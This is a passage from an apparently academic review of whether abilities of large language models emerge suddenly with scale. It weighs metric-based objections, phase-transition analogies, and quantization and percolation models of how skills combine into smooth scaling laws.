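Wei and colleagues gathered published results for five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In most of the tests, the model read a few worked examples and then answered a new question, without further training. They plotted the scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

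One test, from a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks called BIG-Bench, was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion weights for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On a test of word meanings called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected the network's design was the cause, but PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion weights without the design changes they had suggested.

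Some techniques also helped only models above a certain size. Writing out the steps of an argument improved answers only in models with at least about 100 billion weights. Writing out intermediate results helped with eight-digit addition from 40 million weights, a size about 2,500 times smaller.

Many tasks did not jump. Wei and colleagues had two co-authors sort 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Nearly 60 improved smoothly with size, 25 jumped with the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA models, and others jumped only with PaLM. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped. For example, "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, while "modified arithmetic" jumped.

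The models in these graphs are also far apart in size. GPT-3's two largest versions differ by a factor of 13, PaLM's by 9 and Gopher's by 39. If one model scores at chance and the next scores well, the score may have risen suddenly or gradually between those two sizes.

### The scoring objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. In a list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench that Wei compiled by hand, the abilities appear under only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and two of these, "exact match" and "multiple choice grade", account for over 92 per cent of the cases. Exact match gives a point only if every token of the answer is right, and multiple choice grade only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option.

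Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, and the researchers scored the same answers in two ways. Performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size when scored by exact match, but improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. They then generated more test questions, because a test of a hundred questions cannot detect an accuracy of one in a thousand. On the larger test, every model did better than chance even by exact match.

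LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model assigns to the options and the correct values, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. They also produced jumps on purpose in networks that process images. In one family, the error in reconstructing photographs fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

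Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that LaMDA's cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a low probability for the right answer, improved at model sizes where the score was still near chance. But on three tasks where the answer is a piece of text, metrics that give partial credit still showed a jump. On three such tasks, the loss curve also bent at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply. Both groups found improvement in small models that the score didn't show, but they disagree about whether it explains the jumps.

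In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues limit their claim to some of the reported abilities and say that language models may still have others that are truly emergent. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

### What the scoring formula implies

Their argument rests on a formula for exact match. Suppose that a model with $N$ weights has a loss of $cN^{-a}$ per token. The probability of a correct token is then $e^{-cN^{-a}}$, and when the loss is small it nearly equals the error rate. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance that an answer of $L$ tokens is entirely correct is

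$$A=\exp\!\left(-L\,c\,N^{-a}\right).$$

Accuracy is 10 per cent when $LcN^{-a}=\ln 10\approx2.30$, and 90 per cent when it is about 0.105. To go from 10 to 90 per cent, the loss must fall by a factor of 21.9, so the model must grow by a factor of $21.9^{1/a}$, whatever the answer's length $L$. This factor is about 22 for $a=1$ and about 480 for $a=0.5$.

A longer answer therefore needs a larger model but does not make the rise steeper on the logarithmic axis that such graphs use. If $N_{1/2}$ is the size at which half the answers are correct, the formula becomes

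$$A=2^{-(N/N_{1/2})^{-a}},$$

which is the same curve for answers of one token and of a million. This is a crossover, and fails the fourth criterion in the same way as Ising's chain of spins. One can make the curve steepen with $L$ by plotting accuracy against the error per token, but the threshold then moves towards zero as $1/L$, which violates the second criterion.

The formula also implies that exact-match scoring can explain where the steep rise in accuracy occurs, but not why it is steep. On a logarithmic axis, accuracy for a single token rises as steeply as accuracy for five, but at smaller model sizes. With $a=1$, the curve for five tokens is the curve for one token shifted to model sizes five times larger. Exact match therefore moves the steep part of the curve into the range of sizes that developers tested.

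GPT-3's results on three-digit addition allow a rough check of the formula. Krakauer and colleagues quote accuracies of 1 per cent at about six billion weights (6.7 billion, according to Wei and colleagues), 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Fitting the formula to the smallest and largest of these models gives $a\approx0.93$ and predicts 8.3 per cent at 13 billion, though the prediction could be anywhere from about 6 to 10 per cent because the 1 per cent is rounded. On the fitted curve, accuracy rises from 10 per cent at 14 billion weights to 90 per cent at about 390 billion, a 28-fold increase in the number of weights.

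One successful prediction is weak evidence, but it shows that these three points can be explained without a jump. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* describes GPT-3's accuracy on multi-digit addition as flat and roughly random up to 13 billion weights. But 8 per cent accuracy on three-digit sums is dozens of times better than guessing, even though it looks close to zero on a graph that runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

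The formula cannot hold for very small models, because at 2.7 billion weights it predicts one correct sum in about 44,000, which is worse than guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent.

In a multiple-choice test, the score on each question flips from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the model's top choice. The average over hundreds of questions jumps only if most of them flip at about the same model size. If their difficulty varies widely, the average rises gradually. A steep rise in the average therefore suggests that the questions share a requirement, such as a particular skill or the ability to follow the multiple-choice format.

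### The dispute since 2023

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replied directly, using two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, to compare models at intermediate points of training. It measured accuracy and two continuous quantities, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. A model that assigns 25 per cent to each of four options has a Brier score of 0.75, and the score improves as soon as the model shifts some probability to the right options. All three measures began to improve only when the pre-training loss, the average penalty for predicting ordinary text, fell below a certain value.

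Harsh scoring, then, is not the whole explanation for these two benchmarks. But the pre-training loss is a result of training that depends on model size, data and training time, so an experimenter cannot set it directly as one sets a temperature. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) treats the loss as a better predictor of ability than the number of weights, and so describes emergent abilities as transitions during training. If the loss alone determines the score, small and large models follow the same curve. The bend then stays in one place but does not sharpen as models grow, so by the fourth criterion it is a crossover.

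Researchers have not settled on one view. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys about a hundred papers, and Krakauer and colleagues observe that most of these equate emergence with a sudden appearance. The survey still describes performance that stays near chance and then jumps at a threshold.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a text from October 2026, credits Schaeffer and colleagues with showing that the measures underlying the scores follow a smooth and predictable power law. This overstates the finding, because Schaeffer and colleagues assumed a power law to illustrate their argument and said that the argument did not depend on it. They measured arithmetic at four model sizes, and the two largest differed by a factor of 26. Under their formula with $a=1$, almost the entire rise from 10 to 90 per cent fits into a gap that wide. Such wide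 spacing makes it hard to establish either a jump or a smooth curve.

### Size and the data ratio

In scaling studies, the horizontal axis shows size, where the solved models of learning have the data ratio. A language model's nearest equivalent of the data ratio is the number of training tokens per weight, which follows from the figures that Wei and colleagues list:

| Family | Smallest model | Tokens per weight | Largest model | Tokens per weight |
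|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 125 million | 2,400 | 175 billion | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | 2.1 million | 125,000 | 137 billion | 4.9 |
| Gopher | 417 million | 720 | 280 billion | 1.2 |
| Chinchilla | 417 million | 750 | 70 billion | 19 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 98 | 540 billion | 1.4 |

In all five families, the ratio of training tokens to parameters falls as the models grow. Every version of GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio drops 1,400-fold from the smallest to the largest. GPT-3 gained abilities as the ratio fell, whereas a perceptron with two-valued weights that grew on a fixed number of examples would cross its threshold from having enough data to determine the rule to having too little.

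Comparisons between model families show no threshold in this ratio either. On MMLU, the Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights had 28 tokens per weight and scored at chance, while the largest Gopher model had 1.2 and did much better. In other results, more data per weight seems to help. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. That PaLM model had 13 tokens per weight, more than either of the others, but it also differed from them in data quality and design.

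Hoffmann and colleagues argued in 2022 that developers had been training language models on too little data. Their 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, was trained on about 19 tokens per weight, and the rule of thumb that followed is about 20. If a developer keeps this ratio fixed, a model with ten times the weights trains on ten times the tokens. A perceptron that grows this way never crosses its threshold. At any large size, 1.1 examples per weight leave the rule it is learning undetermined, and 1.4 determine it. A jump in a family of models with a fixed ratio must therefore have a cause that the perceptron lacks.

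The first criterion raises a related problem, because the task in the teacher-student models grows with the network, while three-digit addition stays the same. A closer parallel would be an experiment that lengthens the numbers as the models grow and tests whether accuracy, plotted against a ratio such as tokens per weight, changes more steeply in larger models.

Some experiments vary a quantity that looks more like a physicist's control parameter. Wei and colleagues mention linguistic studies in which a network learns a rule of grammar once examples of it reach a certain frequency in the training text, with the number of weights and the training compute held constant. Berti and colleagues describe how performance collapses at what they call a phase transition point when engineers store a trained model's weights with fewer and fewer digits. In larger models, the collapse comes at a lower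 precision. Precision per weight does not depend on the number of weights, so it meets the second criterion better than scale does. But if the collapse keeps moving to lower precision as models grow, there is no fixed precision around which it can sharpen.

### How narrow should a transition be?

Under the $1/\sqrt N$ law for finite networks, a transition involving all the weights of a large model would be extremely narrow. For a perceptron with 13 billion weights, the chance of storing random labels would fall from 90 to 10 per cent as the number of labels per weight rose by 0.0016 per cent. The curve fitted to GPT-3's addition scores rises from 10 to 90 per cent accuracy over a 28-fold increase in model size. One width is measured in labels per weight and the other in model size, but the gap is so large that this difference hardly matters.

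Intermediate scores do not entirely rule out a jump. When a parity machine with three hidden units passes its threshold, its error drops from 50 to 28 per cent and then declines gradually. Between 13 and 175 billion weights, GPT-3's accuracy might likewise have risen gradually to 15 per cent, jumped to 60 and then risen gradually again. Checking this would require models at closely spaced sizes in that range.

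A defender of the analogy can reply that one ability may depend on very few weights. Suppose that a rule takes up $k$ weights of a much larger network, and that a fraction $f$ of the $D$ training tokens are examples of it. The relevant data ratio is then $fD/k$. If developers train a model of $N$ weights on $20N$ tokens, this ratio rises in proportion to $N$, although the number of tokens per weight stays constant. For example, if a rule needs 1,000 weights and 1.249 examples for each of them, and one token in ten million is an example, the model must train on 12.5 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, that is the training set of a model with about 620 million weights. A larger model can therefore cross a threshold because it is trained on more data.

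The reply gives size a physically sensible role, but it does not cover GPT-3, whose versions all trained on the same number of tokens. A larger version saw no more examples of addition than a smaller one, so if it crossed a threshold, it must have done so because training used the examples better. Another weakness is that even a small rule gives a fairly narrow transition. In the storage problem, the change from 90 to 10 per cent takes an increase of about 6 per cent in the data ratio with 1,000 weights, and less than a doubling with ten. To spread the change over a factor of 28 in size, one has to assume that the test combines many such rules with thresholds at different sizes.

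A small rule also creates a problem for the analogy itself. If an ability depends on only ten weights, that number does not grow with the model, and the ability's transition is as blurred in a network of a trillion weights as in one of a billion. Mainwood's definition would then give no grounds for calling it a phase transition, because the sequence of ever larger models has no singular limit. A defender of the analogy needs an ability that depends on few enough weights to explain a broad rise, but on more of them as models grow.

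### Three objections from complexity science

Krakauer and colleagues accept that the jumps roughly resemble phase transitions but list three differences. The first is that it is unclear whether abilities have phases at all, or whether the jumps are continuous improvements under other metrics. A phase is more than a level of performance. Water and steam differ in density, compressibility and much else, and each can persist under conditions that favour the other. In the wide two-layer networks, the universal and specialized phases differ in the overlap between individual hidden units, regardless of the error. Nobody has described two such states for three-digit addition in a language model.

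Their second objection concerns the horizontal axis. Temperature is a single number, while "scale" stands for a huge collection of interdependent weights, interdependent tokens, or both. This difference alone is not decisive, because temperature also summarizes the motion of a vast number of molecules. But that summary works because two samples of water at the same temperature and pressure behave alike, which may not be true of two language models of the same scale. GPT-3 with 175 billion weights and PaLM with 62 billion used nearly the same training compute, yet they differ on the 14 tasks mentioned above. Wei and colleagues themselves recommend treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

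The third objection is that no one has shown that a jump in accuracy reflects a reorganization inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues think that outward behaviour cannot establish a new phase, because training fits a language model to text that already contains a great deal of structure. They compare the jump to what happens when a computer program does nothing useful until a programmer adds the last control loop. Nobody would call the resulting discontinuous improvement in performance emergence.

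Krakauer and colleagues do name a result that would meet the objection. As a network grows, its error on new cases sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. They do not count this as emergence, since ordinary linear regression can do it too. But in work that Guth and Ménard were still preparing in 2025, the peak of the error coincides with a qualitative change in the covariance spectrum of the learned weights, which describes how their variation is spread over different directions. The spectrum changes from an exponential to a scale-free form. It measures internal organization independently of the score, as the third criterion requires. However, the network was convolutional, a type commonly used for images, and not a language model.

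### The case for a substantive analogy

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the abilities are emergent in the full sense and that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss the point. In his view, deep networks are complex nonlinear systems whose capabilities arise from simple parts working together, as emergent properties do in physics, chemistry and biology. He cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ affected the trained network as much as redrawing all of them.

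Any network with nonlinear activations has these properties at every size, including networks whose scores improve smoothly, so the properties do not single out a phase transition. Even a double pendulum, which has only two parts, moves chaotically. If extreme sensitivity to the starting weights determined the size at which an ability appears, that size should vary between training runs, which would blur the threshold. Havlík's argument gives a reason why abilities are hard to derive from the behaviour of single neurons, but it does not predict a threshold in size.

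The physicist Ross McKenzie, whose review *Emergence* defends the phase-transition view of language models, defines an emergent property as one that a system's parts do not have. He adds that no one has established whether discontinuities are necessary or sufficient for such a property. By this definition, a model's ability to add is emergent even if it improves smoothly, since no single artificial neuron can add numbers. Claiming a phase transition requires separate evidence, for which the review relies on the 2022 graphs.

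Hong and Hong also cite large models to support the transition they see in a small one. They take GPT-3 as evidence that internal representations cross thresholds, and say that PaLM and GPT-4 continue the pattern. But the published jumps for GPT-3 and PaLM are in scores, which do not directly measure representations. As Hong and Hong note, OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4's architecture, so one cannot plot its performance against model size.

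Two other kinds of work support the analogy more firmly, though neither supports a transition driven by scale. The theory of wide two-layer networks shows that a network with smooth activations can have a sharp threshold in the amount of data, but the control parameter in that theory is the data ratio. Language models also build some mechanisms abruptly, such as induction heads. According to Kendiukhov, when induction heads form, the benefit that models get from earlier text rises from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits), and this rise is about the same in small models as in large ones.

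### A change in understanding or only in the score

The two sides also use different standards to judge, from a model's outputs, whether it has acquired something new. Wei and colleagues count an ability as present when performance is well above chance. They concede that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, but add that it cannot explain why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly improve. Schaeffer and colleagues would expect a real emergent ability to appear under every reasonable metric.

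Krakauer and colleagues require evidence from inside the network. They define emergence as the network forming a small number of new internal variables that can be used to predict its behaviour without following every weight. They distinguish this from emergent intelligence, in which a system uses such variables to solve a broad range of problems with little effort. They consider emergent intelligence unproven for language models.

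Two models might both get 80 per cent of three-digit sums right in different ways. One might use a patchwork of shortcuts, such as always getting the last digit right and estimating the others, while the other computes each carry but makes occasional slips. Exact match would score them equally, and a metric that gives partial credit might not distinguish them either. To show that the second model has learned the rule, researchers would have to find a quantity inside it that represents the carry, change that quantity and check that the answer changes accordingly. The model should also correctly add numbers longer than those it trained on.

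Such evidence can be hard to interpret even for a small model. Researchers trained a transformer called OthelloGPT only on legal moves in the board game Othello, and reported that it had formed an internal representation of the board. A later study described the same representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the representation produces the model's moves. OthelloGPT also did not involve scaling. To support a claim about scale, researchers would have to measure the same internal quantity in a series of models of closely spaced sizes, and check whether its onset becomes sharper when both the models and the task are larger.

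## How can many sharp transitions add up to a smooth loss curve?

Some abilities of language models seem to appear abruptly, but a model's loss on ordinary text falls smoothly with scale. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, quote the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla models. With $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens, the loss is

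$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

(Arora and Goyal misprint the first constant as 1.61.) The first term is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The other two are power laws, so multiplying the weights or the data by ten always roughly halves the corresponding term. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, and 1.81 for one with ten times as much of both. The total falls by only 6 per cent, but the part that training can still remove halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. The curve has no jump or kink at the size where a model learns to add.

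The loss curve can be smooth if the loss is a sum over a great many skills, each of which a model learns abruptly but at a different scale.

### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a model in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, using three assumptions. First, prediction requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Second, networks learn the most useful quanta first. Third, the $k$-th most common quantum is needed in a share of cases proportional to $k^{-(a+1)}$, where $a$ is a positive constant.

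Take $a=1$, so that the frequencies are proportional to $1/k^2$, and suppose that each case needs exactly one skill. The first skill is needed in 61 per cent of cases, the second in 15 per cent and the tenth in 0.6 per cent. After a network has learned $n$ skills, the share of cases that need an unlearned one is

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{k>n}\frac{1}{k^2}\approx\frac{0.61}{n}.$$

The share left is 5.8 per cent after 10 skills, 0.6 per cent after 100 and 0.06 per cent after 1,000. The first few steps are easy to see on a graph, since the second skill cuts the share from 39 to 24 per cent. The 101st removes only 1 per cent of what is left, so the later steps merge into a smooth power law.

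Suppose every skill takes up the same number of weights. The number of skills a network can hold is then proportional to $N$, and the error falls as $1/N$. If every skill instead needs 100 examples in the training set, learning the tenth skill requires a training set of about 16,000 examples, and learning the hundredth requires about 1.6 million. Learning ten times as many skills takes a hundred times the data, so the error falls as $1/\sqrt D$. For other values of $a$, the error falls as $N^{-a}$ and as $D^{-a/(a+1)}$.

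In real text the frequencies of skills fall off much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured how the loss of language models falls as the number of weights grows, and found an exponent of about 0.083. If $a$ has that value, the most common skill is needed in only 8 per cent of cases, and after the model has learned a million skills, 30 per cent of cases still need one it hasn't learned. Halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills, so no single skill visibly changes the total loss.

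To test the mechanism, the researchers built a task with 500 subtasks. Each input names a subtask and supplies 100 bits, and the network must say whether three particular bits, different for each subtask, contain an odd number of ones. The subtasks occurred with power-law frequencies ($a=0.4$). As the researchers enlarged the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples, or the hidden layer from 10 to 500 units, the average loss fell roughly as predicted. On each subtask, networks failed below a certain scale and succeeded above it. The experiment shows that steps can add up to a power law when the data have the right structure, but the researchers designed these data to have it.

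### Deriving the steps from training

The quantization model assumes that a skill is either fully learned or not learned at all. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives the course of learning for the same kind of task. In this model, the strength of each skill is the product of two trainable numbers. Each number speeds up the other's growth, like the two heads behind an induction head, so the skill's strength follows the logistic curve of the simplified equation for on-line learning. A skill that occurs half as often takes twice as long to learn. The exponents for model size and data are the same as in the quantization model.

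Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to the first skill, then predicted when an ordinary two-layer network would learn the next four. The predictions worked whether the team varied the training time, the data or the width of the network.

None of these logistic curves is a phase transition. If a skill starts at 1 per cent of its final strength, it rises from 10 to 90 per cent of that strength while the training time grows 2.8-fold. This factor is the same for common and rare skills, and their sum is still a power law. A smooth total therefore doesn't show whether the individual skills are learned suddenly or gradually.

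Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, found components that do sharpen. Their teacher adds up the outputs of many hidden units whose weight vectors are at right angles to one another. The $k$-th unit contributes with strength $k^{-\beta}$. The student sees each example once and trains both of its layers together. The activation has no linear or quadratic part, so a student unit feels almost no pull towards a teacher unit until the two already overlap noticeably. For one example of such an activation, the squared overlap $q$ with a teacher unit of strength $s$ obeys, while $q$ is small,

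$$\frac{dq}{dt}\approx 8\,s\,q^2,\qquad q(t)=\frac{1}{1/q(0)-8st}.$$

With 2,048 inputs, $q$ starts at about 1/2,048 when the initial weights are random. The formula diverges at a definite time, and nearly all the learning happens just before then. At 90 per cent of that time $q$ is only 0.5 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 5 per cent. Ren and colleagues proved that as the number of inputs grows, the rise takes up a vanishing share of the wait. Measured in units of the wait, it therefore gets steeper with size, as a transition should. But the length of the wait depends on how close the random starting weights happen to be to the teacher's, so this is still an escape from a plateau rather than an equilibrium transition.

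Learning the $k$-th unit takes a time proportional to $k^{\beta}$ and removes a loss proportional to $k^{-2\beta}$. After $n$ units, a loss of about $n^{1-2\beta}$ remains. Since $n$ grows with time as $t^{1/\beta}$, the loss follows the power law $t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$. For $\beta=0.8$, the hundredth unit takes 40 times as long as the first, and the loss falls as $t^{-0.75}$. A student with $m$ hidden units can learn roughly $m$ teacher units, so its loss levels off near $m^{-0.6}$.

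The hard part of the proof is handling interference, since several student units may approach the same teacher unit. Ren and colleagues show that once one of them has matched it, that part of the error disappears and no longer draws the others toward it. But for the student to learn every teacher unit, the proof requires the number of inputs to grow at least as the 24th power of the number of teacher units. Their simulation, with 2,048 inputs and 1,024 teacher units, is far outside that range, and it used the exact average loss instead of random examples. The loss still fell with computation at roughly the predicted rate. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) also reports a power-law curve for a quadratic activation.

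### Staggered thresholds in the amount of data

In these derivations the steps occur at different training times. They can also occur at different data ratios in equilibrium, as in the wide two-layer networks of Barbier and colleagues. Hidden units with larger output weights in these networks need less data to specialize because they affect the labels more.

In one example the output weights take four values, ±1.34 and ±0.45, in equal numbers. As the data ratio rises, the student first aligns with the units whose weights are ±1.34 and later with those whose weights are ±0.45. Each change involves half the hidden units, however large the network, so each is a phase transition in the physicists' sense. If the output weights are drawn from a bell curve, the student's overlap at any data ratio is positive for units whose weights exceed a threshold in magnitude and zero for the rest, and the threshold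 falls as the data ratio rises.

Simulations that started near the teacher's weights agreed with the predicted overlaps. However, the strengths in these examples do not follow a power law, so the work supports the claim that thresholds are staggered but not any particular scaling exponent.

Nam and colleagues and Ren and colleagues assume a power law in the frequencies or strengths and derive another from it. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) instead assumes that barrier heights follow an exponential distribution. If the wait at a barrier grows exponentially with its height divided by a temperature $T$, as in the escape law for metastable states, then the share of barriers that training has not yet crossed at time $t$ is $t^{-T/h}$, where $h$ is the average height. This is a power law, derived without assuming another one.

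The quantization model can be partly checked against fitted exponents. Given the Chinchilla formula's exponent of 0.34 for model size, it predicts 0.25 for data, and the fitted value is 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, networks learn skills strictly one after another and the two exponents are equal, which seems closer to published results. Neither model is intended as a complete account of scaling.

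Michaud and colleagues note another weakness of their model. It treats weights and data as independent limits on the number of skills a network learns, but in practice larger networks learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a law for training that repeats the same text many times. In this law, the number of weights and the amount of distinct text together determine how many skills a model learns, because repetition adds no new rare skills.

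### Abilities that need several skills

Each case so far has needed only one skill. Suppose a task needs eight, each works with probability $s$, and failures are independent. The chance that all eight work is $s^8$, which is 6 per cent at $s=0.7$, 43 per cent at 0.9 and 92 per cent at 0.99. Okawa and colleagues attributed sudden learning to this kind of multiplication in 2023, as Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. The product can rise steeply, but the rise is a crossover because a product of eight smooth curves is smooth.

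Arora and Goyal reach a similar result without assuming that failures are independent. In their theory, understanding a piece of text requires a random set of skills, and the model's competence at a skill is its success rate on texts that need it. They take the scaling law as given rather than analysing training, and they assume that mistakes in understanding track the removable part of the loss. They then use random graph theory to bound how unevenly those mistakes can fall across different skills.

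For example, suppose that each text needs eight skills and the model makes mistakes on 5 per cent of texts. Their bound guarantees that for 80 per cent of skills, the model fails on at most about one in six of the texts that need them. The corresponding limit is 31 per cent for pairs of skills and 56 per cent for combinations of four. Halving the loss, which takes roughly a tenfold increase in scale, lowers the limit for pairs to about one in six. Another tenfold increase does the same for combinations of four.

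This could explain how a model becomes competent at combinations that never occur in its training text, since there are far more combinations than texts. But the guarantees improve gradually as the loss falls, and the theory contains no phase transition. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

#### Percolation

A true transition can arise when skills or facts link up into a network. Lubana and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall". Both are divided into ten classes, and an entity can have only properties from its own class. The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps it learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and several tasks improved at nearly the same time. After about 10,000 steps it began to correctly combine entities and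 properties that had never appeared together in training.

Lubana and colleagues explain the last change by percolation, the formation of a connected cluster that spans a large part of a network. If the training text has described a man as tall and as walking, and a lawyer as tall, a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "walking". With few links, the entities and properties of a class form many small clusters, and most pairs have no chain between them. A large cluster appears once the number of links passes roughly the square root of the number of possible pairs. A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, so about 400 links are enough.

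In an infinite network, the share of nodes in the largest cluster is zero until the density of links reaches the threshold, and then grows in proportion to how far the density exceeds it. This is a continuous transition, with link density as the control parameter and this share as the order parameter.

The transformer's results matched part of the theory. When Lubana and colleagues changed the number of properties, the point at which the transformer began to generalize moved in proportion to the square root of that number, as the theory predicted. On a second task, unscrambling sentences, that point moved in proportion to the number of properties raised to the power 1.5, and to nearly its square when they doubled the number of entities. They have no explanation for these exponents. They did not test whether the curves steepen as the language grows, so the transition is established for the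 network of links but not for the transformer.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies the same idea to links between skills. A model can combine two skills if a path of links connects them. In a large random network, a giant cluster forms when each skill has more than one link on average. If the cluster contains a share $\gamma$ of the skills, the chance that it contains all four skills of a task is $\gamma^4$:

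| Links per skill | Share of skills in the cluster | Chance for all four skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 94% | 78% |

The order parameter has a kink at one link per skill, but the score rises so slowly at first that a test would hardly detect the kink. Multiplication, which made a smooth rise look abrupt in the earlier example, therefore hides a real threshold here. Tasks that draw on skills of different levels blur the threshold further, because each level has its own threshold and the score averages over them.

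### Are the skills of language models discrete?

All of these models show that discrete skills could produce a smooth loss curve. Michaud and colleagues looked for such skills in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text. They measured the loss of seven models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but more often it fell at several. In the quantization model, the loss on a token falls gradually when predicting it relies on many skills, which networks acquire at different scales.

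This explanation is hard to refute, because enough small steps can add up to any smooth curve. The abrupt curves are also weak evidence, since each model size had only one training run and a sudden drop may be noise. Unlike in the artificial task, the losses on individual tokens did not separate into learned and unlearned groups.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify individual skills. For each token, they computed the gradient, the direction in which training would change the weights to predict it better. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same part of the network. They sorted 10,000 tokens into 400 groups by gradient similarity, and many of the groups were coherent, including one of tokens that continue a numbered sequence.

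If group sizes reflect how often each skill is needed in text, the scaling of the loss implies that they should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. The small difference matters because halving the loss takes thousands of times as many skills with an exponent of −1.08, but 18 times as many with −1.24.

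The groups come from the smallest Pythia model and only from tokens that it already predicted almost perfectly. These tokens contribute very little to the average loss, which depends mostly on tokens the models predict badly. The grouping therefore suggests that a trained model has recognizable skills, but it cannot show that each appears all at once as models grow. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

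A skill can develop gradually even when performance improves abruptly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that models gradually learned internal features while their performance stayed poor, and then suddenly mastered the whole task.

To test whether learning is discrete or gradual, Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models of each size from different random starting weights. The spread of results would be more informative than the average. Suppose the loss on a token is 4 bits without a skill and close to 0 with it, and the average over all runs at some model size is 2 bits. About half the runs should be near 4 and half near 0 if the skill is discrete, whereas most should be near 2 if learning is gradual. The model sizes need to be closely spaced, or the experiment may miss the range in which both groups occur. Also measuring the skill inside the network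 would guard against mistaking a late gain in performance for a sudden change in what the model has learned.

Two separate groups would show that the skill is discrete, but not that it appears at a phase transition. A phase transition would also require the range of sizes in which both groups occur to narrow, relative to the size at its centre, for versions of the skill that take up more weights.
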